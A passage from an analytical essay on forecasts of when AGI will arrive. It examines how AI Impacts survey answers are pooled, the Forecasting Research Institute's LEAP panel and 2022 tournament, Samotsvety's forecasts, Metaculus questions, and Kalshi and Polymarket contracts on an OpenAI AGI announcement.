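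The rule fails when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero however many other people disagree. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, which forces the pooled figure to 100%. If both occur, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Such answers were common in the 2023 survey, where at least half of those who gave a probability for FAOL within ten years said 0%. In any given year, many of the fitted curves are also so close to 0 or 1 that a computer treats them as exactly 0 or 1.

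An analyst can get around this by raising every answer below a chosen floor to that floor and lowering every answer above a matching ceiling to that ceiling. The result then depends largely on the floor. For answers of 0%, 50% and 90%, a floor of 0.1% gives a pooled chance of 17%, a floor of 1% gives 31%, and a floor of 10% gives 50%. Adamczewski therefore rejects the method for headline figures, but he uses it to show how much information the arithmetic mean discards. On the survey's data, the mean is roughly equivalent to the geometric mean of odds with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. He finds that extreme, since the survey includes questions about people's 10% and 90% years.

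### Averaging years instead

Averaging the years that people name works poorly because a date can be only a few years too early but millions of years too late. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years. Four "never" answers among about 870 would be enough to produce that mean, because the team recorded each "never" as 100 million years.

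Taking the median of the years avoids this problem and gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. If half of the individual curves have reached 50% by 2050, then 2050 is the median year for reaching 50%, and 50% is the median probability for 2050.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers in their 2019 survey, then combined the curves by taking the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. They had planned to average the probabilities instead, but switched because earlier research suggested that median parameters give more accurate forecasts and are less sensitive to outliers. They published the results of both methods.

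Their method of taking the median shape and the median scale separately can give odd results, because the two numbers describe a person's curve only as a pair. The average wait under a gamma curve is *k* × *θ*. Suppose three people have shapes of 1, 3 and 5 and scales of 40, 20 and 10 years, which give average waits of 40, 60 and 50 years. The median shape is 3 and the median scale is 20 years, which gives a wait of 60 years, the longest of the three.

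The choice of method made little difference to the 50% year. Zhang and colleagues' main method gave 2060, and the mean of probabilities gave nearly the same year. On AI Impacts' 2016 data, their method gave 2058 and the mean gave 2061. But their method produced a steeper curve, so the two methods' probabilities differed more for years well before and well after 2060.

### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data with new code, which AI Impacts planned to use for later rounds. He changed the curve by using flexible distributions, pooling with the median, and combining the answers about HLMI and FAOL. His curve reaches 50% in 2073.

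| Curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities (published) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities (published) | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For FAOL's 50% year, Adamczewski's own table has 2110, while his text has the published 2116.)

Almost all of the 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the two questions. The flexible distributions and the pooling rule have little effect on the 50% year. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate, his methods give 50% years very similar to the published ones. In a rough check that joins the published points in the table with straight lines, the plain average of the HLMI and FAOL curves reaches 50% in about 2080. Combining the questions under the original pooling rule would therefore also have given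 a date in the second half of the century.

The pooling rule matters a great deal away from the 50% point. The published FAOL curve averages the answers, and it doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents think full automation is close to impossible. Adamczewski's combined curve uses the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are, so the curve reaches 80% in 2103. That is seven years before the published curve for HLMI alone, even though the much later FAOL answers make up half of the combined curve's weight.

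For early years the median has the opposite effect, giving a lower probability than the mean, and this matters more for 2040. The probabilities that some respondents gave for 2043 show this without any curve fitting. For HLMI, the mean was 35% and the median 30%. For FAOL, the mean was 12% and the median 2%, because most respondents put the chance close to zero and a few put it high. Adamczewski's combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, so it is below 20% in 2040. The plain average of the two published curves is about 25% in 2040.

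His confidence in these choices varies a lot.

| Change | Effect on the result | Adamczewski's confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the range of individual curves | None on the curve, large on how people read it | Very high |
| Combining HLMI and FAOL | Large | Moderate |
| Pooling with the median | Large | Very low |
| Flexible distributions | Minimal | High |

Someone could adopt both changes he is sure about and still report 2047 for HLMI. He calls the arithmetic mean a reasonable option and says he chose the median only for convenience, because it gives the same result for years and for probabilities. The 2073 date is best read as an example of how far a defensible choice can move the headline date, not as a correction of 2047.

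The case for combining the questions rests partly on how people use the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both, though seven articles are a small sample. He thinks that one figure will always spread furthest, and that if researchers don't supply a combined one, readers will pick whichever suits them.

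A critic could object that if people think of "all tasks" (HLMI) and "all occupations" (FAOL) as different events, the combined date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski answers that anyone who objects to mixing should also separate the people who named years from those who named probabilities. But those two groups answered questions about the same event, with the same definition, while it is disputed whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event.

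Combining the HLMI and FAOL answers also requires choosing how much weight to give each question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. If he had counted every person once, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight and the combined date would have been earlier.

### How widely respondents disagree

A pooled curve doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and the chance by 2103 anywhere from 25% to 100%. He shades only this middle half in his charts because a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

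Combining the two questions widens the range, but respondents disagree nearly as much about HLMI alone. 15% of them put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4% or less, and another 15% put it at 75% or more. Some of this disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

The shaded band around the average in the published charts shows only how precisely Grace and colleagues know that average, because they drew it by repeatedly taking random samples from their own respondents and recalculating the average. It doesn't show how much the respondents disagree, so a casual reader could easily mistake a narrow band for a consensus.

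Adamczewski advises against reducing the survey to the year a curve reaches 50%. For a short summary, he recommends two points on the curve: surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. Where there is room, he would add the range of the middle half. This is good advice with any pooling rule, because two points, unlike a median year, show how uncertain the forecast is.

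Reports on the surveys still mostly lead with the median year. Sarma and colleagues, writing for policymakers in 2026, summarize the 2023 round by its median years for HLMI and FAOL, and Portfolio does the same for the 2024 round. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, a range that the median years don't show.

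## Panels of experts and superforecasters

The AI Impacts surveys are short, and any payment for taking part doesn't depend on accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a smaller group whose members answer five or six questions roughly every month, explain their answers in writing and can win prizes for accuracy. In spring 2026 the experts' median answers implied about a 22% chance of AGI by 2040. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave more than twice that chance to machines that can do every task.

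### Who is on the panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute sought the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed computer scientists with highly cited or highly rated papers, economists who study AI and technology, staff of leading AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations. It also let the people it invited recommend others. Over the first three rounds, or "waves", which began in June 2025, 339 experts completed at least one survey. Of these, 119 worked in policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry and 68 were economists.

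The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The superforecasters seem to take the work seriously. Their median time on each survey was 90 minutes, compared with 44 for the experts, though the institute pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000.

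The accuracy prizes depend on scoring rules like Brier's, which on average reward forecasters most for reporting what they believe. The prizes can do little to improve answers to a question about 2050, since nobody will know the answer for decades. Requiring written explanations may help more, because forecasters have to think of reasons for their answers. Panel members wrote 1.7 million words of explanations in the first three waves, and human and language-model judges award prizes for the best ones.

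LEAP has a lower response rate than the AI Impacts surveys. Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other 59 experts presumably came through recommendations. Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with everyone on the original lists. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on risks from AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the lists. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the lists.

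The institute corrects for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones. After weighting, the shares were 12% and 16%, and the main results of the first three waves hardly changed. Weighting can only correct for traits that the institute has recorded, so it would miss, for example, a tendency for people who find AI exciting to accept the invitation. But it does adjust for two of the most obvious possible sources of bias, which AI Impacts' published averages do not.

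### The AGI question

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used the strict test described earlier. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025.

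Panel members estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

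(A footnote to the institute's summary describes the threshold differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so anyone who had it in mind would have given later dates.)

To get a forecast without the supposition, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8.

| | If the panel agrees before 2100 | With no supposition |
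|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. The same method gives a conditional probability of 27% by 2040 and an unconditional one of 22%. For superforecasters, the institute's summary gives only the conditional median year, 2047, which implies an unconditional probability of 40% by that year.

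Multiplying medians from two separate questions is only a rough method, and three invented experts show how far off it can be.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Dev | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ela | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.8 × 50% = 40%, but the median of the experts' actual forecasts for 2050 is 20%. The results differ because Dev and Ela rank differently on the two questions. If they swapped their answers in the middle column, the three forecasts for 2050 would be 57%, 40% and 8%, with a median of 40%. The shortcut works well if the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely, but checking it requires the individual answers.

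LEAP's 22% chance by 2040 is surprisingly low next to AI Impacts' 46%. LEAP's definition of AGI looks easier to meet in several ways, because the AI needn't do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. But their AGI has to be on sale and has to beat professionals near the top of their fields.

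Wording may explain some of the difference. LEAP's definition refers to "every" non-physical occupation, and AI Impacts' respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations than about tasks. Their 2024 answers imply a 14% chance by 2040 for all occupations, so LEAP's 22% lies between their results for occupations and for tasks. The mix of professions probably matters less. Half of LEAP's weighted expert sample are economists and policy researchers, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the professions in the first three waves.

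### Settling the question by a vote

The institute can use outside data, such as employment statistics, to resolve many LEAP questions. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the institute will ask the panel to decide when it has arrived.

A vote could come well after the capability. A company might have a system for some time before selling it at a low enough price. Panel members would then have to be convinced that it outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation, when most of them have first-hand knowledge of only one or two. If the vote came three years after the capability, the chance of the capability by 2040 would equal the chance of a vote by 2043, which is about 27%. A five-year delay would make it 31%. Delay can account for part of the gap between LEAP's forecast and an even chance by 2040, but not for most of it.

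It is also unclear who will vote. When the institute launched the panel, it promised monthly surveys for at least three years. A forecaster who expects the vote in 2050 has to imagine a panel probably made up mostly of different people.

The institute had trouble with a similar question in Wave 1. It described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for what had happened. Experts' answers averaged 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The first version of the report presented the 23% as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress.

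The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that this mixes up three quantities: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will win the vote, and the share of the panel that will choose it. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. Suppose they think the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of picking it by mistake if it isn't. Their chance that "rapid" wins is then

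0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The share of votes can be different again. In titotal's example, 49 of 57 members would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 11 would if it weren't. (The post says 13 at one point, but its totals match 11.) The best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, the forecaster should give the average outcome, about 20 votes or 35%. If the penalty is the size of the error, they should give the more likely outcome, 11 votes or about 20%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a survey, especially when the question is three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

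After the criticism, the institute changed its report to give 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid", but it defended the question. Ezra Karger, who helps to run the panel, argued that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone decides what counts, and that asking people to predict their peers gets useful answers even from someone who would insist on calling any future "rapid". In reply, titotal argued that a single number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may see even odds of rapid progress, or may think that the panel votes at random. Asking people both what they expect and how they think the panel will vote would solve this, but would make the survey longer.

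The Wave 8 question avoids the worst of the problem because the institute asked for the probability of a majority, not a share of votes. But the answers are still probabilities of a vote, which can differ from the probability of AGI. If the panel had a 90% chance of recognising AGI by 2040 and a 5% chance of declaring it wrongly, a 22% chance of a vote would mean a 20% chance of AGI. This two-point correction is smaller than the one for a delayed vote and goes in the opposite direction.

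The institute still summarises its results loosely. The heading above the Wave 8 figures gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, but omits both the vote and the supposition. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Wave 5, where it says the institute's full report differs greatly from its blog post. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how they are portrayed.

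### Changes of mind between Waves 1 and 8

LEAP's main advantage over one-off surveys is that the institute can ask the same people again. It first did so in Wave 8, though not with a question about AGI. In that wave and an earlier one, panel members forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

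The averages for people who answered in both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters, all rose.

| | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because these are the same people, new members can't have caused the rise. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within a level of their starting point. The averages rose mostly because slightly more people became more impressed than less impressed, not because the whole group gradually changed its mind.

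The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended up close to them. The level they most often considered most likely rose from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 to "technology of the century" by Wave 8. Experts put the chance of Level 9 or above by 2040 at 32% in Wave 1 and 35% in Wave 8. That 35% fits reasonably well with a 22% chance of a vote by 2040 if something like AGI is the most plausible route to those levels, but someone could also expect AI that falls short of the panel's definition to have an enormous impact.

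### The 2022 tournament

The institute had gathered forecasts of AGI from a different group four years earlier. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, a researcher who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams through four stages of forecasting and debate. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

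Here a single person was to decide whether AGI had arrived. Participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The median answers were:

| | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
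| Specialists in AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 11% by 2040 for superforecasters and 24% for experts. The samples are tiny. Most participants skipped the question, and those who answered may have been the most interested in AGI.

The experts' 2022 forecast for 2050 was close to LEAP's 40% in 2026, while the superforecasters went from about 20% by 2050 to 40% by 2047. The comparison is rough because the people, definitions and judges differed, but it matches the pattern in LEAP's repeated question, where superforecasters moved further and caught up with experts. Past accuracy gives little reason to prefer the experts' original view. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

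In their written arguments, the teams disagreed over how much weight to give a few recent years of AI progress. People who expected AGI soon extrapolated from the language models of the previous year or two, and some thought that making existing systems larger would be enough. Those who expected it later looked back over about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed, and thought that AGI would need a new breakthrough.

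Some teams also cited other people's forecasts as reasons for their own, including those from Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. One team suggested deferring to such sources when there was no strong argument against them. The tournament forecasts are therefore not fully independent of those sources, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

A follow-up survey produced much lower numbers than the tournament. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. A straight line between the superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 would put the chance at about 42% by 2070. ChatGPT came out during the follow-up, so news about AI should have raised the estimates.

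The follow-up survey defined AGI more strictly, as something that could cheaply and completely replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered it, compared with about 30 in the tournament. If those who skipped the original question were more sceptical, the tournament figures were too high for superforecasters as a whole. The follow-up answers may also have been less careful, because the survey offered no rewards and involved no discussion. It isn't possible to tell from the results which of these differences mattered most.

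Superforecasters' views on economic growth suggest that the definition of AGI mattered a good deal. In the tournament, they thought it fairly likely that Bostrom would one day announce AGI, but their median estimate of the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100 was only 2.75%.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, gave much earlier dates in January 2023. Its updated AGI timelines (Samotsvety, 2023) define AGI's arrival as the moment when someone develops a system that can pass an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine and the human contestants try hard to prove that they are human. The contestants have to be in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and can consult experts. The group told its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition and not to worry about edge cases.

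Eight members took part. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The years in which they thought the chance would reach 50% were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. Six of the eight gave a year before 2040, and the median is 2038, but the two latest answers pull the average to 2041. Pooling the probabilities with the geometric mean of odds instead gives almost the same results (30%, 63% and 82%), because nobody's answer was close to 0% or 100%.

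A few months earlier, the group had put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%. Samotsvety attributes the increase to more time spent thinking, hands-on experience with the newest systems, and a change of method. Its members relied less on general formulas for how often long-awaited technologies arrive and more on picturing AI progress year by year, including possible setbacks. They thought the probability for 2030 would be about 20% higher without one such setback, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

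Some recent articles present this forecast as new. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) dates "10% chance AGI by 2026; 50% by 2041" to January 2026, and TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) also reports that eight Samotsvety forecasters updated their forecast that month. The numbers match the January 2023 forecast, so the 2026 date is almost certainly a mistake. Samotsvety's 2041 forecast predates GPT-4 and doesn't show what its members think now.

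The panels' forecasts for 2040 vary by a factor of about four.

| Forecasters | Answers from | What decides | Chance by 2040 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Nick Bostrom | 11% | about 2077 |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | Nick Bostrom | 24% | about 2056 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Turing test | 47% | 2041 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel vote | 22% | 2057–58 |
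| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel vote | under 40% | after 2047 |

(Except for Samotsvety's 2041, the figures come from straight lines between published points.)

The widest gap is between the tournament's superforecasters and Samotsvety, two groups with excellent records who answered less than three months apart. Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Neither group used Metaculus's definition, which includes robotics, although 80,000 Hours says both did. The tournament's participants also answered a second question that was closer to Samotsvety's, about when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve coding problems at the level of a job interview and learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. A system that passed Samotsvety's test could probably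 do most of the other tasks, so the superforecasters still expected a similar event nearly two decades later than Samotsvety did.

ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts may have made a difference, but the low answers in the tournament's follow-up survey suggest that it didn't change most superforecasters' minds. The most likely remaining explanation is that the participants differed. Samotsvety's members had followed AI much more closely, and most had read a long report on its dangers. Samotsvety warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. 80,000 Hours says that the tournament's superforecasters knew less about AI, and that some of their forecasts of how fast the computing power used to train AI would grow had already proved wrong.

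Both groups are skilled forecasters, but they gained that skill mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, so it doesn't settle which group to believe. Samotsvety's knowledge of AI gives it some advantage. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months by more than AI experts did, which helps Samotsvety's case. But many people who follow AI closely were drawn to it because they already expected AGI soon, and a group of eight volunteers is too small to tell whether their forecasts reflect what they had learned or what they believed at the start.

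## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Anyone can post a forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus and change it at any time. In the second half of 2026, its forecasters gave a better than 75% chance that a single AI system will meet a set of four conditions by 2040. Answers from LEAP's experts, who were asked about a different definition, implied a 22% chance. Traders on prediction markets bet money on their forecasts, but the AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known markets of this kind, are little help with 2040 because they end by 2029 and pay out based on what OpenAI announces.

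### How Metaculus combines forecasts

People who answer a date question on Metaculus use sliders to draw a curve that spreads their probability over the possible dates, and they can leave some of it beyond the last date on the scale. Metaculus combines everyone's latest curves into a "community prediction" by taking the arithmetic mean, as Grace and colleagues do.

Unlike the AI Impacts average, the Metaculus average gives recent forecasts much more weight. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest (*n* = 1) to newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√*n*. When someone revises an old forecast, it counts as the newest. If all 1,900 forecasts on the harder of its two AGI questions still count, the newest 60 carry half the total weight.

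The weighting keeps years-old forecasts from slowing changes in the curve, but it also makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of forecasters. The most recent forecasters may have joined because of a burst of AI news. In spring 2022, after several striking AI papers, about 60 people joined one of the AGI questions within a few days, increasing its number of forecasters by a fifth. If nobody else updated, those newcomers would have held more than four-fifths of the weight.

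### Two sets of four conditions

Anthony, a Metaculus user, posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. A harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August. Each asks when someone will publicly announce a single system that can do four things.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
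| Language and knowledge | Get 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Technical problems | Match the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Put together a detailed 1:8 model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

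The easier question requires a "single" system to have all the skills and to be able to explain what it is doing, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. So a company couldn't meet the conditions by bundling a chess program with a chatbot.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, who wrote that AI had met three of the easier question's four conditions and only the 1984 Atari game remained. He credited the three to different models (GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5). The question strictly requires one system to meet all four, but a newer model could probably repeat those three. If he is right, the date the question resolves depends heavily on when someone trains a general system on the game.

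For the harder question, robotics is probably the main obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-4o already averaged 88.7% on the multiple-choice test in 2024. The robot has to demonstrate the Ferrari model or something similar only once, according to the copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A single Turing test is also enough if Metaculus's administrators think it was well designed.

Forecasts on a third Metaculus question suggest that the date for the first general AI system is a poor guide to when AI will match human thinking. The question is how long after weakly general AI the first *superintelligent* AI will appear, and the median in the second half of 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to the median for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Adding medians gives a rough estimate, and only 357 people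 answered the third question. But this order makes sense if forecasters expect AI to surpass people at intellectual work before a robot can build the car.

The conditions could also turn out to be too easy. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that meets the harder set of conditions won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Only seven people had traded, so this is more like a small poll than a market forecast.

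### Sixteen years earlier, then three years later

The Decoder reports that the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about two years later, and January 2026 about a year after that. The number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 over the same period, so some of the shift may come from new people with different views. However, the AI Impacts date also moved much earlier in 2023, and in that case Grace's team could rule out a change in the sample.

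The expected wait then stopped shrinking. In December 2024, the Metaculus median was 11 December 2026. By the end of October 2025, it was 17 October 2027. The date had moved ten months later in ten months, so forecasters still expected to wait about two years. In the second half of 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, the first clear sign in almost two years that the wait was shortening.

The median date for the first general AI system moved much more. In 2020 it was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters put it at April 2030. By October 2025 their median was more than three years later, and by the second half of 2026 it had moved most of the way back.

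| Date of forecast | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Chance by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | over 75% |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | about 72% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | about 66% |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | over 75% |

(The figures of 72% and 66% come from a straight line between the two nearest dates. The true curve probably bends, which would make them slightly higher.)

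Some of the move to later dates in 2025 would have happened even if nobody had learned anything. In February 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance by October 2026. If they had spread that chance evenly over the period, about 10 percentage points would have fallen before the end of October 2025, and they had to drop those points when no such system appeared. The new median would then be late 2031, when the old curve reached 55%, since (55 − 10) / 90 = 50%. The actual median had moved to June 2033, so the passage of time accounts for about half of the change. The other half arose either because forecasters became less optimistic or because less optimistic people were forecasting.

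Most of the move back to 2030 came after mid-March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's copy of the question still showed September 2032. Metaculus doesn't collect reasons with forecasts, so it's hard to tell which developments changed people's minds.

The forecast chance of AGI by 2040 has changed less than these dates have. When the median moved three years later, the chance fell by only about ten percentage points. In Metaculus's latest figures it is back above 75%, and probably around 80% if the curve keeps rising slowly after October 2036. Metaculus forecasters put the chance above 50% in all four snapshots.

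### From a price to a probability

A prediction-market contract usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 60% chance expects an average payout of 60 cents, so buying at 50 cents looks like a good deal. Someone who gives it a 40% chance would rather bet against it. On Kalshi and Polymarket, each "Yes" contract has a matching "No" contract. If one trader pays 50 cents for Yes, another pays 50 cents for No, and the exchange holds the dollar until the outcome is known. Traders who think the price is too low buy until it rises, so a price of 50 cents roughly means a 50% chance.

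A trader who stakes $10,000 moves the price more than one who stakes $10, so the price is not a simple average of opinion. This is an advantage if the people who bet the most know the most, but it also lets one rich enthusiast set the price in a small market.

Manifold works similarly, but people trade in a play currency called mana. Its users have created a separate AGI market for each year, and the probabilities form a cumulative curve. The markets define AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. In April 2025, the page for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* showed an 80% chance before 2040 and 81% before 2041. A few months earlier, traders had given a 57% chance before 2029. The curve therefore resembles Ben's in the first section, with most of its probability in the next few years and a long, nearly flat stretch afterwards.

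Another market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies the harder Metaculus question. In April 2026 its "expected" year was 2036, while the Metaculus median a month earlier was September 2032. The two results may be consistent, because the expected year is a mean, and a few forecasts near the end of the century pull a mean well past the median.

### Bets on what OpenAI will announce

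The main real-money contracts depend on a company's statement. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a crypto wallet's listing of the Kalshi contracts, each contract pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and OpenAI is the source used to settle it. The Polymarket contract also requires an announcement by OpenAI or its official representative, but it allows "a consensus of credible reporting" as evidence.

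| Platform | Event | Date of price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | April 2026 | 15¢ |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | April 2026 | 26¢ |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | April 2026 | 44¢ |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | June 2026 | 12¢ |

OpenAI could announce AGI before building it, because the claim would attract customers and investors. It could also build AGI and avoid the word, for legal reasons or to avoid attention from governments. Under its agreement with Microsoft as of early 2025, Microsoft would lose access to new OpenAI technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which made any announcement a commercial decision. If Google or Anthropic built AGI first, the contracts would pay nothing unless OpenAI made its own claim before the deadline.

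Oddly, the Kalshi prices also make an announcement more likely in the last eight or nine months of 2026 (15%) than in the whole of 2027 (26 − 15 = 11%). Traders may have seen a particular reason for OpenAI to make the claim in 2026, but it's at least as likely that the 15% price was too high. Polymarket's contract for 2025 traded at 27 cents early that year, and the last trades recorded in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* were at a tenth of a cent.

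In a busy market, sceptics would correct an error like that by trading against it. Someone certain that OpenAI would make no announcement could have bought No on Polymarket for 88 cents in June 2026 and collected $1 at the end of the year, a return of about 14% in seven months. But according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, the contract had only $9,139 of liquidity, the money backing offers to trade. A large order would have pushed up the price of No and eliminated the profit. Smaller traders could still have earned something, but a few hundred dollars isn't enough to attract a professional.

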